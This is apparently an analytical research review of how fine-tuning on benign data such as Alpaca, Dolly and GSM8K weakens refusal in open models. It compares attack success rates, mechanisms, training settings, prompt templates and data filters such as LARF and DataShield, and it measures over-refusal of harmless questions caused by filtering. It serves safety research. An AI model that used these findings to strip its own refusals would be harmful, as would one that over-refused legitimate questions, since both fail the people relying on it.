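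The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The two scores have no common scale, so a bigger rise in one does not necessarily mean a bigger change in behaviour. Harmful requests and Alpaca instructions also differ in subject, which could keep them apart on the map even if the model had stopped treating either group as dangerous. Finally, all four explanations predict a rise in compliance, which either a few hidden harmful entries or a thousand lists could cause. The analysis describes what fine-tuning changed in the model but cannot identify which examples were responsible.

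Wang, Zhang and colleagues tracked model weights during benign fine-tuning and found that they drifted steadily towards what the paper calls danger directions, while the safety directions did not change. Some examples contributed more to this drift than others. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the gradients for learning a task and for preserving safety tend to conflict, so improving performance on the task reduces safety somewhat.

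### Refusal overridden in the last layers

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) also conclude that fine-tuning leaves much of a model's safety training in place. They argue that alignment mostly teaches a model to route harmful requests towards a refusal, and that fine-tuning disturbs this routing near the output.

They began with Llama 3.1 8B, trained it further on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, and then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. To follow the decision through the model, they converted the activations after each layer *ℓ* into scores *z* for every possible next token, as if that layer were the last. They compared the best-scoring token from a list of refusal words *R* with the best from a list of compliant openings *C*:

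$$m_\ell=\max_{t\in R} z_\ell(t)-\max_{t\in C} z_\ell(t)$$

A positive margin *m* means the refusal score is higher than the compliance score. Before fine-tuning, the margin became positive in the late layers. Afterwards, the refusal score still rose through those layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the margin never became positive.

The researchers then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin, but a large recovery was expected because that layer's activations determine the next token almost directly. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that the fine-tuned later layers could still override a refusal.

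Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in each part of the model. In one component of the last layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. The lost refusals may partly explain the rise, because the measure uses the gradients of refusal answers, which tend to be small when a model is nearly certain to refuse and to grow as refusal becomes less likely. This effect does not explain why sensitivity continued to fall in the middle layers.

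Refusal was also easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to 0%, and after 5,000 benign examples, 50 were enough. Starting each response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the ASR from 59.60% to 2.12% without any training. This effect is weak evidence that the old safety training survived, because a model could continue an apology with a refusal by imitating ordinary text. The recovery after ten safety examples is better evidence. Consistent with this, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it.

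None of this tests whether fine-tuning erodes safety whatever the content, because Guo and colleagues used only Alpaca and Dolly as benign data, and both contain borderline entries.

### Maths problems and dialogue summaries

GSM8K is a better test because it consists of school maths problems about things like shopping and sharing, with worked answers, and almost nothing in it could be close to a request that a model would refuse. SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries, is nearly as remote from harmful requests. If training on such data weakens refusal, borderline content is not necessary for that effect.

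The results conflict. He et al. found an attack success rate of 41.0% after training on 100 random maths problems. Wang et al. found 3% after training on 1,000 maths problems and 2% after 1,000 dialogue summaries. Both papers tested on the 520 requests in AdvBench, but their experiments differed in almost every other way.

| | He and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Llama 3.2 3B |
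| Maths problems | 100 | 1,000 |
| Weights trained | All | A small added set (LoRA) |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Examples per update | 20 | 4 |
| Updates | 25 | Probably 1,000 |
| How ASR counts success | Top rating from GPT-3.5 | No refusal phrase |
| Judge for the average score | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| ASR after maths | 41.0% | 3% |
| Average score after maths | 2.7 | 1.06 |

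Wang and colleagues do not state the model or the number of updates beside these results, but other figures in the same table match those from their runs of 1,000 updates on Llama 3.2 3B.

The counting method is unlikely to explain the gap, because keyword counts usually come out higher than a judge's top ratings and so should have raised the second study's ASR. The average scores, which both papers took from a judge model, are also far apart. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap either. The five runs by He and colleagues had a large standard deviation, 17.5 points, but the standard error of their average is only about 8 points.

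Wang and colleagues also used more updates, smaller batches and a higher nominal learning rate, which should normally do more damage, so these settings don't explain the difference in results. But learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning are not equivalent, because a given rate has a different effect when it applies to a small added set of weights. The main remaining explanations are the model and the choice of LoRA.

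Guo and colleagues' comparison isolates the training method better. They fine-tuned the same two models on Alpaca examples, either by updating all the weights or with LoRA. The table shows the ASR on HEx-PHI and the score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, ASR | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B, ASR | Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
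| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

With 100 examples, full fine-tuning removed most of Llama's refusals, while LoRA left the model slightly safer than before. This 73-point gap between methods is large enough to account for the 38-point gap between the two maths results. The two methods also used different learning rates and batch sizes, so LoRA itself may not explain the whole 73 points.

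Full fine-tuning also considerably reduced the models' general ability. Llama lost almost 14 points on MMLU after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. A customer who checked the model's quality would probably have rejected it. For Qwen, however, 100 examples raised the ASR by 56 points but lowered the MMLU score by less than 5, so general damage does not fully explain the rise in ASR.

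Fine-tuning on maths data can badly erode safety, at least in Llama 2 when all its weights are trained. Hsiung and colleagues found that dialogue summaries can too, in Llama 2 models they had aligned themselves. Borderline content therefore cannot be necessary for the effect. But innocuous data does not always do damage. Wang and colleagues' results show that a model can train on a thousand answers, none of them refusals, and still refuse harmful requests.

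### Learning rate, batch size and averaging

If training settings determine how far safety falls, choosing them well should prevent much of the loss. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue this most directly in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, blaming poor optimisation choices for many of the safety problems that other researchers had treated as an unavoidable consequence of fine-tuning. By choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of updates, they reduced unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%, as measured by a keyword count.

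The paper also proposes keeping a running average of the weights during training, so that a few large updates have less influence on the final model. In tests on Llama models fine-tuned on the Dolly, Alpaca and ORCA instruction datasets, this preserved safety better than existing methods that need extra safety data.

Later papers have found the same sensitivity to training settings that Qi and colleagues did. Guan and colleagues found that harm from their selected examples rose with the learning rate and levelled off above about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and they recommend a lower rate as a simple precaution. Fine-tuning on the maths problems that He and colleagues ranked as most harmful did much less damage with batches of 50 than with batches of 10 or 20.

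Not everyone accepts that good settings remove the problem. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss of safety as an inevitable cost of gaining capability, and derives theoretical limits on how well a model can keep both. These limits apply even to two fine-tuning strategies designed to protect safety, and depend partly on how similar the datasets are. The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest, because a reduction from 16% to 5% still leaves some unsafe responses. A theoretical limit also doesn't imply that ordinary training comes anywhere near it, so most published runs could be losing far more safety than they need to.

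### The text around the prompt

Software that runs a chat model wraps each user's message in a template, which may include special markers, a heading such as "Instruction", or a standing reminder to be safe. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the same GSM8K maths problems with each of five templates, keeping the training settings constant. Each result is an average over three runs.

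They tested the models on DirectHarm4, which they built for this study. The last column shows results for models trained with the template in the first column but tested with chat markers and Meta's recommended safety prompt.

| Template in training | ASR before training | ASR after, same template | ASR after, safety prompt in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 11.75% | 40.08% | 0.42% |
| Alpaca's template | 16.25% | 57.50% | 0.08% |
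| Chat markers | 2.75% | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| Chat markers and Alpaca's template | 4.75% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Chat markers and safety prompt | 0.00% | 18.08% | 18.08% |

With the same template in training and testing, the attack success rate after training ranged from 11.00% to 57.50%. Qi and colleagues used the fourth template in 2023, so some of the loss of safety in their well-known results may have come from the template around the Alpaca examples.

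The safety prompt worked well only if the model had not seen it in training. A model trained with the prompt learned to answer every message that followed it, and its attack success rate rose from 0.00% to 18.08%. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it afterwards. This lowers task performance somewhat. Before training, the model solved 20.3% of maths problems. After training with chat markers alone, it solved 33.4% with the same template and 30.0% with the safety prompt added. With the other templates, adding the prompt lowered the score by around 10 points.

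These results support the claim that ordinary data is enough to weaken refusal, but they fit poorly with a general rise in compliance. If the model had simply become more willing to answer everything, changing the template should not have restored most refusals. The model seems to have learned, in part, to answer messages in a certain format, much as Xiao and colleagues' models became more willing to answer harmful requests for poems after training on poems.

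The effect of fine-tuning on school maths can vary widely even within a single model. Lyu and colleagues found an attack success rate on AdvBench of between 0.26% and 10.83% after training when the training and test templates matched. He and colleagues got 41.0% with the same model, test and source of maths problems. Lyu and colleagues used a higher learning rate and six passes through the data, and their judge was GPT-4, while He and colleagues used GPT-3.5.

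### Differences between near-identical runs

Some of these differences may be noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measured how much safety results vary when only minor details of training change. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly. They trained each combination five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. They counted how many of 440 harmful requests each model fulfilled.

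After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one random seed and 82% with another. Results also varied across five tests of the same model, because chat models normally pick their words partly at random. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

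Fine-tuning still raised the harmfulness of every combination substantially, so noise cannot explain the effect itself. Noise does cast doubt on small differences, because a nine-point gap between seeds is larger than many of the gaps between datasets that other papers report from a single run. The exact size of the gap between seeds may not apply to well-aligned models, because the paper's links lead to versions of Llama and Mistral without chat training, which had less safety to lose.

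### Training a model on its own answers

A test in the same paper counts against the broadest version of this explanation. The researchers kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, had the Llama model answer them itself, and fine-tuned it on those answers. Harmfulness was much lower than after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the model became a little safer after one pass, but further training left it slightly less safe than it began.

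A short calculation shows why a model's own answers should have little effect. Suppose that the model gives answer *a* to question *x* with probability *p*(*a* | *x*), and that the training answers are random samples from the model. The average push on the weights at the start of training is then

$$\sum_a p(a\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(a\mid x)=\nabla\sum_a p(a\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

Training on the original answers changes the model's weights because those answers differ from what the model would have written. If the model had written the answers itself, the updates from different answers would cancel out.

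So fine-tuning alone is not enough to cause much damage, even when the training data consists largely of answers. The answers also have to be unfamiliar to the model. The test does not show which kind of unfamiliarity matters, because using answers the model wrote itself removes several differences at once. These answers match the model's usual format and length. They also include refusals to any questions the model would have refused, so training on them does not teach it to stop refusing. The researchers conclude that the content or format of the data is the main cause.

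### Equal subsets, unequal damage

Training settings also cannot explain why different parts of the same dataset have such different effects. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues ranked highest by gradient produced an attack success rate of 66.5%, compared with 3.8% for the 100 ranked lowest. Both sets consisted entirely of answers, and the model, learning rate, batch size and number of passes were identical. The standard deviations over five runs were 5.5 and 1.3 points, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

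Guo and colleagues dispute the importance of such rankings. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful answers, and the attack success rate was still 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. With a different ranking method, the lowest-ranked examples gave 66.7%. They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning is enough to disrupt refusal, and that the choice of examples only affects how severe the disruption is.

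But their first ranking, as they describe it, measured similarity to harmful answers without subtracting similarity to refusals. He et al. had found that this kind of ranking does not work. On Alpaca, fine-tuning on the lowest-ranked examples gave an ASR of 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the highest-ranked. The 52.7% is therefore poor evidence that even the safest parts of Alpaca do serious damage, although the result for random examples does show that the damage can occur without anyone selecting bad examples.

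The two sides can be reconciled to a large extent. As a rough approximation, the distance that the weights move towards compliance is

$$\text{drift}\approx \eta\,T\,\bar a$$

where *η* is the learning rate, *T* the number of updates and *ā* the average push towards compliance from each update. The settings fix *η* and *T*, while *ā* depends mostly on the examples and how they fit the model. A gentle run can make risky data look harmless, and an aggressive one can make mildly risky data look dangerous. In a one-pass test by He and colleagues, halving the batch size from 20 to 10, which doubles the number of updates, raised the ASR for the lowest-ranked examples from 7.3% to 23.5%. A five-pass run with batches of 10 gave only 6.5%, however, so that increase may not be reliable.

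Fine-tuning on helpful answers does not always erode safety. Training on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Zhang and colleagues rated safest made Llama 3 safer than it was before.

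## How much safety returns when suspect examples are removed

After training on the 1,000 Dolly examples that DataShield rates as riskiest, Llama 3 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 91.00% on DirectHarm4. This shows what those examples can do by themselves. In ordinary use, though, a model trains on them alongside thousands of others, which might dilute their effect or do the same damage without them. To find out how much of the loss they account for, researchers have to take them out, train on the rest and measure how much safety returns:

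$$\text{share of the rise removed}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{unfiltered}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{filtered}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{unfiltered}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{before training}}}$$

Research on data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to its training examples, applies a similar standard. According to *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers commonly judge an attribution method by comparing its scores for training examples with what happens when they retrain the model without those examples.

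A removal test needs a control, because a smaller dataset also means less training. The natural control is to remove the same number of examples at random.

A removal that doesn't restore safety is also hard to interpret, because the removed examples may still have been harmful. Suppose a dataset contains 50 harmful examples and a filter catches 40 of them. The other ten could still do most of the damage, since ten harmful examples were enough to undo much of Llama 2's safety training in the 2023 attack. If removing the suspect examples restores more safety than removing examples at random, the suspect examples were at least partly responsible for the loss.

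### How LARF and DataShield score examples

Layer-Aware Representation Filtering (LARF), the method of Li and colleagues, first looks for the layer of the model that most affects refusal. It strengthens or weakens the weights of one layer at a time by 10% or 20%, then counts how many of 110 harmless requests with alarming phrases, such as "kill time", the model refuses. The 13th layer had the largest effect in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the 18th in Qwen2.5.

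LARF then takes 100 harmful requests and pairs each with a harmful answer and with a refusal. It averages the activations at the end of the harmful answers, and separately at the end of the refusals. An example with activations *r* gets the score

$$\text{score}=\cos(r,\bar r_{\text{unsafe}})-\cos(r,\bar r_{\text{safe}})$$

where cos is cosine similarity. A high score means that the example looks more like a harmful answer than like a refusal.

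DataShield, from Zhang and colleagues, compares the answer in the dataset with the answer that the model would have given. It uses their compliance direction *v*, the average difference in activations between harmful answers and refusals, scaled to a length of 1. For an instruction *x*, the compliance shift score is

$$\mathrm{CSS}(x)=\bigl(h(y')-h(y)\bigr)\cdot v$$

where *y′* is the dataset's answer, *y* is the model's own and *h* is the average activation over an answer's tokens.

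Real layers have thousands of activations, but this example uses two. If *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the dataset's answer has activations (2.0, 3.0), and the model's own answer has (1.0, 1.5), then the difference is (1.0, 1.5) and the score is 1.0 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.8. If the model would have refused, its own activations might be (−1.0, −0.5), and the same dataset answer would score 4.6. An answer identical to the model's own would score 0. The formula therefore gives high scores to examples that replace a refusal with an answer, but an example can also score highly when the model would have answered less readily or differently.

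In practice, DataShield uses the activation at the last token of the prompt in place of the model's own answers, which would take too long to generate. To justify this shortcut, Zhang and colleagues report a correlation above 0.9 between the score and GPT-4's ratings of compliance. But they correlated averages over whole datasets, using both accepting and refusing answers. For Alpaca and Dolly, these answers were stock phrases such as "Absolutely! I'd be delighted". The result shows that the score separates acceptance from refusal, but provides little evidence about whether it can rank two ordinary answers.

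Both methods compare harmful answers with refusals of the same requests, which cancels out much of the subject matter, so neither selects by topic. The examples they select have a recognisable form. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF rated riskiest, between 516 and 872 had point-by-point answers, depending on the model, compared with an average of 276 per 1,000 in the whole dataset. The selected answers averaged about 350 tokens for the two Llama models and 333 for Qwen2.5, compared with 138 across the dataset.

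### Removing a fifth of Alpaca and Dolly

Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 random examples from each dataset, removed the 2,000 that each filter rated riskiest, and trained three models on the remaining 8,000. The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4 and the share of its rise that DataShield removed.

| Model | Dataset | Before training | Unfiltered | LARF | DataShield | Share of rise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
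| Llama 3.1 | Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 39.50% | 32.50% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 | Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 50.25% | 47.00% | 48% |
| Llama 3 | Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 15.00% | 14.25% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 62.50% | 60.00% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 | Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 34.75% | 26.75% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 | Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 52.25% | 51.25% | 39% |

Training on Alpaca raised Llama 3.1's ASR by 50.75 points, and filtering the data reduced that rise by 29.25 points, or 58%. On Dolly, the rise was 69.50 points and filtering reduced it by 33.50, or 48%. If every example did equal damage and the effects added up, removing a fifth of the data would remove about a fifth of the rise. All six shares are larger, so the damage seems to be concentrated in part of the data. Most of the models trained on filtered data are still far less safe than before training.

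These percentages don't measure how much of the damage is due to borderline content, because a filter that removes long, point-by-point answers could restore safety without removing any questions about drugs or malware. The percentages also depend on the test. For the same Llama 3.1 models trained on Alpaca, DataShield removed 87% of the rise on HarmBench and 91% on HEx-PHI.

### Missing controls and repeated figures

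The removal results don't include a test that removed a random 20% of the examples. The effect of doing so is hard to guess, because training on more random examples changed the attack success rate (ASR) in different directions for two models. Llama 3.1 had a much higher ASR after training on 10,000 random Alpaca examples (61.75%) than on 1,000 (26.25%), but Llama 3 had a lower ASR with 10,000 (23.75%) than with 1,000 (36.75%).

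Another filter, GradSafe, can serve as a rough control. It ranks examples by their gradients, and on Alpaca its ranking was backwards for Llama 3.1: the 1,000 examples it rated riskiest gave an ASR of 9.00%, and the 1,000 it rated safest gave 43.00%. Removing the 2,000 it rated riskiest still lowered the ASR slightly, from 61.75% to 58.25%. Losing 2,000 examples therefore probably explains little of DataShield's 29-point reduction. A proper control would still need to match the length of the removed answers, because a filter that tends to remove long answers removes more than a fifth of the text.

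The comparison also lacks a Llama Guard filter, although Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 in their ranking experiments. The results therefore don't show whether removing the most suspect content would have worked as well.

Some of the Dolly figures are doubtful. The three results for Qwen2.5 without a filter (78.50%, 83.50% and 76.21%) are identical to those for Llama 3 after the gradient filter from He and colleagues. The two models' GradSafe results also match. Someone probably copied Qwen2.5's figures into Llama 3's rows. As printed, those rows would mean that both filters made Llama 3 less safe on HarmBench. If the copying went the other way, the 39% for Qwen2.5 has no valid baseline. Neither set of repeated figures appears in the Llama 3.1 rows.

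### Smaller gains against a random baseline

Li and colleagues did include a random baseline when they tested LARF on specialised data. They took 10,000 examples each of programming tasks, questions about medical research (PubMedQA) and maths problems, and removed 2,000. GPT-4o judged the responses to DirectHarm4, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share it rated fully harmful.

| Model | Code, random → LARF | Medical, random → LARF | Maths, random → LARF |
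|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 28.00% → 22.00% | 29.25% → 28.75% | 18.75% → 18.00% |
| Llama 3.1 | 14.50% → 10.25% | 11.00% → 10.25% | 14.50% → 14.50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 37.50% → 31.50% | 25.75% → 20.50% | 26.25% → 25.50% |

LARF beat the random baseline by 4 to 6 points on code, but by less than a point on maths. On medical data, the gain was about 5 points for Qwen2.5 and under 1 point for the Llama models. Among larger models trained on the medical data, the gain was 6 points for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but under 1 point for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

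The code set had far more point-by-point answers than the others, about 259 per 1,000 compared with 7 for maths and 2 for medicine, so LARF may have had more to remove from it. These runs also used a form of LoRA that adapted only two sets of weights in each layer, which may have done less damage to safety in the first place. Li and colleagues give no starting rates from the same judge, so it is unknown how much of the rise filtering removed. They acknowledge that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

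### Filtering by content alone

Reddy and colleagues made the comparison that the DataShield experiment lacks. They removed 20% of Tulu 3, chosen at random, by a judge model's rating of how unsafe the content was, or by gradient similarity to unsafe answers. The table gives averages over three runs. ASR is measured on harmful requests with an optimised string of characters attached, and over-refusal is the rate of refusing OR-Bench's harmless questions.

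| Model | ASR: random | ASR: content | ASR: gradient | Over-refusal: random | Over-refusal: content | Over-refusal: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% | 69.7% | 69.2% | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% | 61.6% | 70.0% | 67.1% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% | 47.7% | 57.3% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% | 63.8% | 73.5% | 66.5% |

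The content filter did slightly better than random removal in all four models, by an average of 2.1 points, with a standard error of about 1 point. The gradient filter beat random removal by an average of 8.5 points. On a second attack, which builds up to the harmful request over several turns, the content filter's advantage was between 0.3 and 2.0 points.

Most of the examples that the content filter removed may not have been suspect at all. The judge gave whole-number scores from 0 to 5, and a random draw settled ties at the cutoff. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of seven very different groups of examples, including maths, code, tables and science. Such uniform rates suggest that nearly all of these examples scored 0 and that the draw took about 15.4% of everything with that score. If *q* is the share of Tulu 3 that scored above 0, then

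$$q+0.154\,(1-q)=0.20,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\approx 0.054$$

On this estimate, the judge considered only about 5% of the data even minimally unsafe, and chance selected nearly three-quarters of the removed examples.

Smaller cuts therefore better isolate the effect of the removed examples' content. For the small Llama model, removing 5% lowered the ASR from 38.0% to 36.3%, and removing 10% lowered it to 35.0%. Both changes are within about two standard errors of zero. Cuts of 20% and 40% raised the ASR to 39.0% and 43.0%. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the judge had begun to discard harmless-looking data that supports safety, which a random draw would also do.

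A content filter can make a larger difference when a dataset contains openly harmful answers. *DATE-LM* added between 66 and 97 such examples to 10,000 ordinary conversations. Llama 3.1 8B's ASR was 4 to 24 points lower without them, so a perfect filter would have achieved the same reduction by removing less than 1% of the data. The small effect of filtering Tulu 3 suggests that the dataset has few such examples, or that filtering also removed refusals from its safety-training collections, which cancelled the benefit.

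### What filtering costs

LARF had little effect on the models' performance on specialised tasks. Accuracy on PubMedQA changed from 76.5% to 76.8% for both Llama models and from 75.7% to 75.2% for Qwen2.5. Scores for code and maths also stayed within a point of the random baseline. The baseline had lost 2,000 examples too, so the comparison does not measure the effect of training on less data.

Reddy and colleagues tested medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.6% after random removal, 45.5% after content filtering and 45.9% after gradient filtering. The three smaller models scored between 19% and 29%, which is too close to guessing to be very informative.

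Exam scores may not reveal a loss of usefulness, because a model can know an answer and still decline to give it. The more worrying result is that content filtering raised refusals of harmless questions by 8 to 10 points in three of the four models, compared with random removal. Under the judge's instructions, medical, legal or financial advice without a disclaimer counted as slightly unsafe, so the filter probably removed some sound advice. Such examples may teach a model to answer sensitive but legitimate questions.

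*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports a worse result for Llama Guard as a screen on incoming requests. Accuracy on OR-Bench's hard set of harmless prompts fell from an already low 13.6% to 2.6% with the screen. Blocking a live request also has a more direct effect than removing a training example, so this is weak evidence about filtered training data.

None of these papers reports a separate score for chemistry or computer security. A filter could therefore make a model much less useful to a laboratory technician or a network administrator without any of these tests detecting it.

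### An experiment that would separate the explanations

In existing datasets, sensitive topics, refused instructions and lists overlap with one another and with answer length. A factorial experiment would vary the three properties independently, with every combination represented:

- The topic is either sensitive (medicine, chemistry or security) or everyday.
- The model either refuses the instruction before training or answers it.
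- The answer is either a numbered list or prose with the same information.

This gives eight conditions. With five random seeds and three models, the experiment needs 8 × 5 × 3 = 120 training runs.

Pairs of instructions could share an answer. "How can I beat a friend at chess?" and "How can I crush and humiliate a friend at chess?" both suit the same advice about openings. On a sensitive topic, one answer could suit both a question about which painkillers are safe with alcohol and a question about which are dangerous with it. Researchers would have to test every instruction on each model and keep only those the model almost always or almost never refuses.

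The keyword experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why this check matters, because just moving an alarming word changed how often Llama 3.1 8B refused. The model refused every time when the word was at the start of an instruction, but only 33% of the time when the same word was at a random position. The alarming wording should vary too, so that the model cannot learn a narrow exception.

Every condition would have 1,000 correct, harmless answers of about 150 tokens, all by the same writer. The learning rate, batch size, number of updates and prompt template would also be the same in every condition. The harmful test requests should not mostly ask for steps, because that could exaggerate the effect of lists.

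Repeated runs are necessary because chance affects training. *MAGIC* (2025) notes that this randomness makes it conceptually difficult to attribute a model's predictions to its data. Each seed should also draw a fresh set of examples, so that a few odd ones cannot decide the result. For each model, the effect of a property is the difference between the 20 runs with it and the 20 without. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of that difference is

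$$10\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}}\approx 3.2\ \text{points}$$

An effect of 10 points would then be clear, while one of 3 points would not. The explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Effect of sensitive topic | Effect of initial refusal | Effect of list format | ASR after everyday prose that the model already answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline content | Large | Small | Small | Little change |
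| Format | Small | Small | Large | Little change |
| Initial refusal | Small | Large | Small | Little change |
| Fine-tuning in general | Small | Small | Small | Large rise, as in every condition |

Sensitive topics might reduce safety only when the model initially refuses the question. In that case the two properties interact, and borderline content matters because it provokes refusals. This interaction would be harder to detect because its estimate has a standard error of about 6.3 points under the same assumptions.

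Since all the answers are harmless, the experiment would not test the effect of openly harmful entries that screening missed. It also would not show how much of the damage from Alpaca or Dolly comes from each property, because that also depends on how common the property is. To estimate this, researchers could label and remove the sensitive entries in Alpaca, then compare the result with removing the same number of everyday entries matched for length, format and initial refusal.
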